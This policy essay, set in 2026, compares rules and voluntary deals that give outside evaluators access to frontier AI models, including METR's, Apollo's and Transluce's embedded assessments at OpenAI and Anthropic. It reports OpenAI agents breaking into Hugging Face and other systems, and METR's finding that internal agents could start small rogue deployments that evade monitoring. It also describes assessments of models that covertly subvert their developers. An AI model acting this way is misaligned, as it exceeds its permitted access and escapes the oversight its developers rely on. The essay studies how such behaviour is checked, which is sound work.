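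The third item matters because when a public chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a virus, a tester can't tell whether the model lacks the information or is blocked from giving it.

The Code also contains a safe harbour, which bars signatories from taking legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's private data, create a serious danger to the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk.

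On paper this goes well beyond what Longpre and colleagues asked for, since it includes free access to unguarded models as well as protection from bans. Its weak point is that signatories publish their own selection criteria and judge the applications themselves. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are enough, and it allows different numbers for different kinds of access. A company could admit 50 teams to the public version and two to the unguarded one, and argue that both numbers were adequate. X also judged its own applicants for public data under the DSA, and at first it approved none.

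A rejected applicant has no obvious remedy under the Code. DRI, the Berlin nonprofit, could sue X because a court held that the DSA gives researchers a right of their own. The Code is a promise that companies make in order to satisfy the Commission, so a researcher who sued over a rejection would have a much weaker case.

The public sees only part of the results. A signatory sends the AI Office a detailed report on each model, along with any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality agreements allow it to share. If no outsider tested the model, the signatory has to explain which exception applied. It has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

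### The first four months of enforcement

The rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) says the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published summaries of their training data.

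The Commission thus began with documents, as it is expected to do under the Act when checking compliance. A spokesman said on 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

But it may not be able to examine many models closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each provider that received a request. By October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament,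 had complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

A regulator with a small staff has reason to let outside researchers do some of the work. Outside reviewers, for example, sought the Tamiflu reports that the European Medicines Agency lacked. The AI Act has no equivalent of the agency's publication policy, so outsiders would struggle to find a similar gap in the AI Office's files.

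### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report on its catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

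SB 53 doesn't require outside review. A company must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess these risks, and disclose in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. Under the law's wording, a company could apparently comply by truthfully reporting that none were. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

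The disclosure rule still has some value, because readers can compare companies and ask why one used no outsiders. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

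Officials see more than outside researchers do. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which may include models the public doesn't know about.

SB 53 exempts these incident reports and summaries from California's public records law, so researchers can't get them through records requests, which is how they got drug trial reports in Europe. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an incident report could describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. But the exemption covers the whole document, whereas European judges made drug companies justify each passage they wanted to hide.

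New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep safety test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on California's. New York's law is stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

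As in California, researchers get only the published documents. Illinois is the exception on hired evaluators, with annual audits starting in 2028. Congress could override some of these laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mainly with cybersecurity. It required several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which AI developers could give the government early access to their most capable models.

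The order first directs officials to develop a classified set of tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency then uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together to "promote secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

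The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to partners, who may get it well before the public does. For example, a developer might plan to give a covered model to banks and power companies on 1 June and to everyone else on 1 July. The government could then have it from 2 May, about two months before an ordinary researcher could test it.

A university might in theory become a trusted partner, but only if the company and the government both wanted it, and only for a security purpose. This part of the order mentions researchers once, when it lets agencies share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The agencies decide what is appropriate. Outsiders can't check the threshold because the tests are classified. A model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't meet it.

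By its own terms, the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

### The White House accord on auditors

Six companies went further on 29 September 2026, when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

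The two-page text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same thing.
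4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor has the fairly narrow task of checking whether the controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. A company that monitored its models for cyberattacks but checked poorly for deception could pass if its monitoring worked as designed. The auditor reports its findings to the board committee, and the accord has no provision for publishing them. The company also picks the auditor, a weakness that Enron's arrangement shared.

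The signatories didn't set any dates at first. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), they agreed with the administration in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord does allow that lawmakers might later turn its commitments into law. It also seems to have had some effect already. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the company, and it presents these agreements as a way of meeting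 its commitments under the accord. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised embedded evaluators before the accord existed, so the accord may not have caused the agreements.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further for independent researchers than any other law, though it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include researcher access under Article 40.

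| | Regulators and other officials | Hired or appointed evaluators | Researchers who choose their own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents; the model, including source code | Experts whom the Commission appoints | No access; may file complaints |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Detailed report on each model | Tests before release, with two exceptions | May apply to the company for free access after release |
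| California's SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Not required, but the company must disclose their role | Published documents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours | Not required | Published documents |
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | None | Assessments that agencies decide to share |
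| White House accord (voluntary) | None | An auditor or evaluator that reports to the board | None |
| DSA, for ChatGPT from January 2027 | Data needed to check compliance | Annual independent audit | Public data; internal data after official vetting |

OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the new duties apply to that function, whose users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. If a voter asks ChatGPT which party to support and it searches the web before answering, the exchange should be covered. Coverage is much less clear when ChatGPT answers from what it learned in training, although the voter may not notice any difference.

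The right to public data may not help researchers studying chatbots much, because a chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the person having it, unlike the many social media posts that anyone can see. A researcher can question a chatbot herself, and would learn more by sending thousands of questions automatically. The Commission's position on scraping in the X case might protect her if she did. But OpenAI could argue that an answer ChatGPT writes on request isn't data that was already public, and no EU court has ruled on this.

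The vetted route to internal data looks more promising. A team could ask which websites ChatGPT cited when Europeans asked about an election, or how often it gave teenagers advice on self-harm. The team would have to justify its request with particular care, because people tell chatbots things they would never post online. OpenAI could also object to disclosing trade secrets. The route is for studying risks to the public in the EU. A team that wanted training code or a checkpoint would therefore have to explain why it needed either one to understand such a risk, and why code or a checkpoint counts as "data".

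OpenAI's European company is Irish, so Ireland's coordinator would probably make the final decision. A team that applied for ChatGPT data at the start of January 2027 would have its answer around the end of April if the coordinator took the full 80 working days.

The Commission hadn't designated any other stand-alone chatbot by mid-September 2026. Chatbots inside designated services, such as Grok on X or the AI answers in Google Search, can fall under the DSA as part of those services. Anthropic's Claude isn't part of a designated service, so European researchers who want its internal data still have to ask Anthropic.

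## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 several frontier AI companies gave outside evaluators access that no law required. Evaluators read the reasoning of unreleased models and studied internal records, and in November four organisations signed agreements to work inside OpenAI. In each case the company and the evaluator negotiated the terms, much as Meta and the academics did for the 2020 election studies.

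### METR's assessment of four companies

The widest of these exercises ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR, the nonprofit that tests AI agents, wanted to know whether agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

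Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier arrangements, METR needed a company's approval to publish an evaluation.

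METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The companies' control over individual facts evidently didn't stop METR from publishing a worrying conclusion.

METR wrote at the start of the report that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It admitted that deciding what was important was subjective. The companies had also removed some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, but METR had seen the missing material, whereas readers of an ordinary company report have no one to vouch for what was cut.

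A bigger weakness is that METR let companies withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. There is no evidence that this happened, but if a fifth company had joined, received an alarming private report and left, the public report could look exactly as it does now. Readers of medical journals had the same problem with unpublished antidepressant trials.

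METR was unusually frank that it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relations with the companies. This affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR challenged redactions only when they seemed fairly serious, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing, but avoiding comparisons is a more serious limitation, because the report gives little help to readers who want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

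### Promises of "employee-like" access

The case for giving evaluators earlier access grew stronger that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo gives other reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage then, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An evaluator who has only the finished model can't check any of this. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion,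 but the argument applies whoever the evaluator is.

In September the heads of several companies endorsed embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz. Altman promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also posted in support.

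OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was much vaguer. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the announcement named no partners and set no terms of access. OpenAI said evaluators "may" come into its offices for the most sensitive work, and that it had allowed this before. The company was talking to METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. Both had already investigated the Hugging Face incident.

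Anthropic named a partner sooner, but one with a conflict of interest. It said it would embed evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm that it is paying at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major customer, with the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in the same announcement, writing that the money should come from pooled or government funds but that neither existed yet. That is true, and someone has to pay the evaluators, but a firm with this much business at stake has a reason to be lenient, as Enron's auditor did when it also earned consulting fees from the company.

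### What evaluators asked for

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They welcomed the pledges and listed five conditions for making them credible:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. They have no other significant business with the company, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
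- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and only within a time limit.
- The company doesn't retaliate, through lawsuits or otherwise, and evaluators have funding that would survive an unflattering report.
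- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one-to-one.

Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail the first condition, because the two companies do a great deal of other business.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and staff of METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that soon became one of OpenAI's evaluators. The METR and Transluce staff were partly asking for better terms for themselves. A company could fairly object to the fifth condition, because METR had just assessed four competitors in the same month, and a senior employee with access to one company's training methods doesn't normally work with its rivals. Financial auditors also see competitors'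 private information, and their clients protect themselves through confidentiality rules instead of withholding their books. The letter's exceptions for intellectual property and security would address much of the risk from published reports, but not the risk that an evaluator leaks something.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a Forum standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. A few evaluators had already adopted it, and the signatories acknowledged that far more work was needed.

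### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR published its most consequential findings about a single company on 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had worked inside Anthropic before, when an Anthropic employee initiated an exercise in which embedded testers attacked the company's systems to find weaknesses. METR discussed some of the results in its four-company report.

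For the new report, METR had access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

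Readers can't check most of this. METR said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up too.

That reason is hard to judge from outside. A method that speeds up AI research might well be dangerous if every developer had it. It would also be valuable to Anthropic's competitors, so the company would have wanted to keep it secret even without safety concerns. Outsiders had similar trouble judging Facebook's reason when it cited privacy to turn researchers away.

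Readers still have some reason to trust the estimate, because METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for not supporting its conclusion and contradicted the company again here. But even an honest evaluator can misread the data. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the redacted evidence for such mistakes, whereas outsiders could work out why two analyses of the Tamiflu trials disagreed.

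Even so, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers (Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni) between the September pledges and its first agreements with evaluators. One of the disputes concerned contact with METR.

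OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company described a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

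Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Nothing like it had happened before, and OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went along. Korbak says he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

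Balesni was negotiating with people at other companies about keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says that senior staff knew about this and supported it, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident, which she says she reported within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to the news site The Information.

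Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing the work the company wanted done, especially if the rule is new or unclear. Outsiders who haven't seen the evidence from OpenAI's investigation can't tell how serious the breaches were, or whether other employees did the same things without being punished.

The dismissals matter for access even if OpenAI was right about the breaches. Evaluators often learn which records to ask for from employees who work with those records. If employees think a careless conversation with an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help cautious employees as well as the company.

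They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR, or for giving evaluators much less access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about five weeks later, so the first fear hasn't come true. The agreements did fall short of what Altman had promised, but the dismissals may not have had much to do with that, because OpenAI had already become vaguer about his promise on 22 September, before they happened.

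### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz considered the partners credible and the work valuable, but thought the terms didn't meet Altman's commitment.

In some ways the terms improved on OpenAI's earlier contracts, excerpts of which appear in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Those contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Results from a model still unreleased at the time of publication were confidential, and so were the terms of the contract. A tester who thought the terms had distorted the findings therefore couldn't freely explain how. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

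| | What it will examine | What OpenAI agreed to open |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | For the first stage, selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints; training data, test results, and records of changes to training; monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged; researchers who can explain the context |
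| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures its own tests may have missed | Samples of checkpoints from that run; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; documents that argue a model is safe |
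| Goodfire | How to monitor, debug and align models during training | Access to the internals of models |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR and OpenAI also tentatively agreed on a second project to test OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI listed source code among the resources evaluators could receive, depending on what each assessment needs. It didn't mention code in its more detailed list for Apollo's first stage or in its description of METR's access. Transluce didn't mention code in its own account of its access either.

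Apollo and Transluce described their terms in the most detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with six people | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Talking to employees | With pre-approved employees; OpenAI must be told before a substantive conversation with anyone else who makes contact | Not on the list of access that Transluce published |
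| Redactions OpenAI can request | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Information from employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Any results about internal-only models |
| What it can tell the public about the limits | Which questions it couldn't assess; how redactions affected its conclusions; when OpenAI declined to confirm something | Which access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed; how this and other restrictions affected its conclusions |
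| Publication | Two reports | One report, with the full version going to a board committee |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also explains how the two will handle disagreements. OpenAI decides on any request for further access. If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first raises the matter with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, and no regulator or court has a role in the process.

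OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Requiring approval is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, though a company could also use it to keep out a researcher it finds difficult.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Anyone can test a released model, so embedded evaluators could add most to public knowledge by reporting on unreleased ones. METR based its overall conclusion in the four-company exercise partly on tests of such models, which shows that evaluators can publish something about them without revealing much.

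The right to report refused requests makes up for some of this. If Transluce asks for ten sets of tests and receives six, it can tell readers that its conclusions leave out the other four, and whether those would have mattered. Reporting refusals may also embarrass OpenAI into granting more requests next time. Transluce will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, which should make them easier to compare with those of other evaluators.

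### Conversations with staff

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, similarly criticised the whole programme. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service where staff discuss their work.

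She thought interviews were important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. The academics who studied the 2020 election at Meta didn't know what they were missing. A message archive might help even more, since an evaluator could search it without knowing whom to ask. But it would also contain a lot of private conversation, and staff might stop writing frankly if they knew outsiders were reading it.

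Apollo's rule about publishing what employees say protects OpenAI from mistakes and gossip, but it can also keep true claims out of the report. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim. If the logs weren't part of Apollo's access, OpenAI could keep the incident out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then only tell readers that OpenAI had declined, and explain how that limited its conclusions.

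OpenAI defended the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, wrote that evaluators were getting "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The company told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about things evaluators learn informally. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to "deepen these relationships over time".

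OpenAI was right that the industry hasn't agreed on a standard, and that is a good reason to start with a pilot. But OpenAI had a detailed proposal in the Forum's letter, published two months earlier, and one of its evaluators was already using AEF-1. The lack of a standard doesn't explain why the pilot gave evaluators less than Altman had promised.

### Paying the evaluators

Transluce, like METR, isn't taking money from OpenAI. OpenAI will cover only Transluce's computing power, equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI previously offered to pay all outside testers, some of whom declined, and said that payment never depended on the results.

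Goodfire's position is less clear. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it could still hesitate to criticise a company that might one day buy it. Readers should therefore treat Goodfire more like a contractor than an auditor, though this doesn't make its technical work less useful to OpenAI.

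An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs the company's goodwill to get access, as METR's choices in the four-company report show. The protected funding that the Forum proposes would help an evaluator keep operating after losing that goodwill, but it wouldn't restore the evaluator's access.

Job moves also create ties between evaluators and AI companies. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and so few people are qualified to do this work that such moves are hard to avoid. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on "cool off" periods.

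### The dispute over Apollo's access

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training".

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed by what he saw as an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told the news site Axios that the company had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it".

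Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo, it wrote that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November, and that the November terms had already fallen short of Altman's promise. It judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

There are four of those claims:

1. OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
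2. Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke models into trying.
3. Models have not tried it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

Records from one part of one model's training could help Apollo check the first claim, but would help very little with the third. To check the third, Apollo would need to examine a large amount of internal use. Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions, and Apollo would recognise every attempt. If Apollo examined 10,000 randomly chosen sessions, it would have about a 10% chance of finding an attempt. It would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance. A clean result from a small sample would be weak evidence that nothing had happened, but OpenAI could still present it as reassuring.

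Chen's word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, since Apollo's assessment has two stages and OpenAI may have meant to start small and add more later. OpenAI also promised only "selected" models and records, so it had room to choose. But its list for the first stage covered models in the plural, as well as test results and monitoring systems. If Meinke described the offer accurately, it was narrower than the one OpenAI had announced. METR's agreement, by contrast, stated from the start that its first phase would focus on one training run.

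Apollo had reason to expect tight limits. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms didn't meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had also warned that embedding might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

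Apollo could at least object publicly, because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this agreement as an essential part of the pilot. A tester bound by the confidentiality terms in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts would have found it much harder to speak up. But no regulator could order OpenAI to provide the records to Apollo, as a Digital Services Coordinator can with a platform. Apollo can only accept the access it is given, withdraw, or keep up the public pressure. The two were still in talks in early December.

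## Which rules gave researchers usable access

The six medical and platform arrangements differ on almost every point that affects a researcher.

| Case | Gatekeeper | What is open | Deadline | Appeal | Control of publication | Penalty | Documented research use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law on trial results | None; anyone can read | Summary results | One year after the main outcome is measured | Outsiders can't force the FDA to act | None by the sponsor | Daily fines; none listed by mid-2026 | Audits of compliance; reviews of drug safety |
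| EMA trial reports | The EMA | Clinical study reports | Loose; large requests arrive in batches | Ombudsman; EU courts | Company proposes redactions, EMA decides | None; the EMA holds the files | Part of the Tamiflu review; checks on journal articles |
| Review panels such as YODA | Usually an independent panel | Individual participant data | None in law; median wait of 123 days in one study | None in law | Researchers, who must report findings | None; the company can withdraw | Publications from 11 of 82 YODA projects by August 2018 |
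| Platforms' own programmes | The company, sometimes with academics | Link data; feed experiments; public posts | None | None | Researchers, after privacy or legal checks | None | Election experiments; papers on link data, some of it flawed |
| DSA, public data | The platform | Public posts and counts | "Without undue delay" | National courts, at least in Berlin | Researchers | Up to 6% of turnover; €40 million for X | Tests of the research tools, which found large gaps |
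| DSA, internal data | National coordinator | Recommendation logs and other internal data | 80 working days, extendable | Courts; mediation for the company | Researchers, under confidentiality terms | Up to 6% of turnover; not yet used | None by mid-September 2026 |

Several studies have looked to other industries for ideas about platform data. AlgorithmWatch's *Operationalizing Research Access in Platform Governance* (2020) searched laws in other fields for good practice, and CDT's *Learning to Share* (2022) examined clinical trials, electricity and the environment. The UK government's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services* found that other sectors had handled similar problems with clearer standards, independent oversight and legal mandates.

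In *Researcher Access to Social Media Data*, Morten, Nicholas and Viljoen (2024) make the closest comparison, between American rules on clinical trial data and the platforms' programmes. They argue that a law achieves little without institutions to carry it out, and that sensitive data need different rules from harmless data. They chose clinical trials because that system was mature and successful, so their study explains what worked in medicine better than it shows which parts were essential.

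### Rules that look necessary

Researchers have rarely been able to rely on access when the company chose who received it. YODA approved 90 of its first 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's patient records and rejected none. X received 143 applications in 2023 and approved none of them before late January 2024, although they covered only public posts. The gap is probably too large to be explained by YODA's applicants being better prepared, although they may have been.

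Drug companies' own databases had a similar weakness. Morten and colleagues cite a 2007 article that counted twelve. Outside experts generally didn't review these databases, and their conclusions tended to be more favourable than those in journal articles or FDA reviews of the same trials.

A public gatekeeper can do much better. BioLINCC, a repository run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), holds patient-level data from heart, lung and blood trials, including data that companies and universities had to deposit as a condition of NIH funding. NIH checks each applicant's research plan and has researchers sign an agreement on how they will use the data. Researchers published over 250 articles from data they obtained between 2000 and May 2016, and Morten and colleagues found no reported misuse.

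The 2020 election experiments were good research even though Meta controlled access to the data. But Meta refused to let the academics invent new kinds of feed, so an independent gatekeeper probably matters most for questions that the company would rather avoid. An independent gatekeeper is also clearly not enough to ensure usable access. Academics selected the researchers for Social Science One, but Facebook still took almost two years to deliver usable data. More than ten months after Europe's vetted route opened, the national coordinators had approved nobody.

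*Post-Post-API Age* (2025) warns that the DSA's rule on public data brings back many of the problems of "independence by permission", because platforms still screen the applicants. Morten and colleagues go further, writing that mandates which leave companies in control of admission or funding "do more harm than good". That claim looks too strong for the cases here, since Democracy Reporting International won its Berlin order under such a mandate and YODA has run largely on company money.

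Researchers also need to be free to publish. This rule is hard to test fairly because findings that a company suppressed would not appear in the table. But companies have had limited influence over publication without compromising the research. Medtronic commented on the drafts about its bone-growth protein as one of several peer reviewers, and both teams still reported results unwelcome to Medtronic. A company can see a draft or propose redactions as long as someone else makes the final decision. Roche's first offer to the Tamiflu reviewers was much worse because it would have kept even the contract secret.

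Researchers need a way to check that the data are complete, and this need gets too little attention. Facebook's link data left out about half of its American users for some 19 months before an outsider noticed. Morten and colleagues blame this partly on the lack of basic totals that researchers could have checked the data against.

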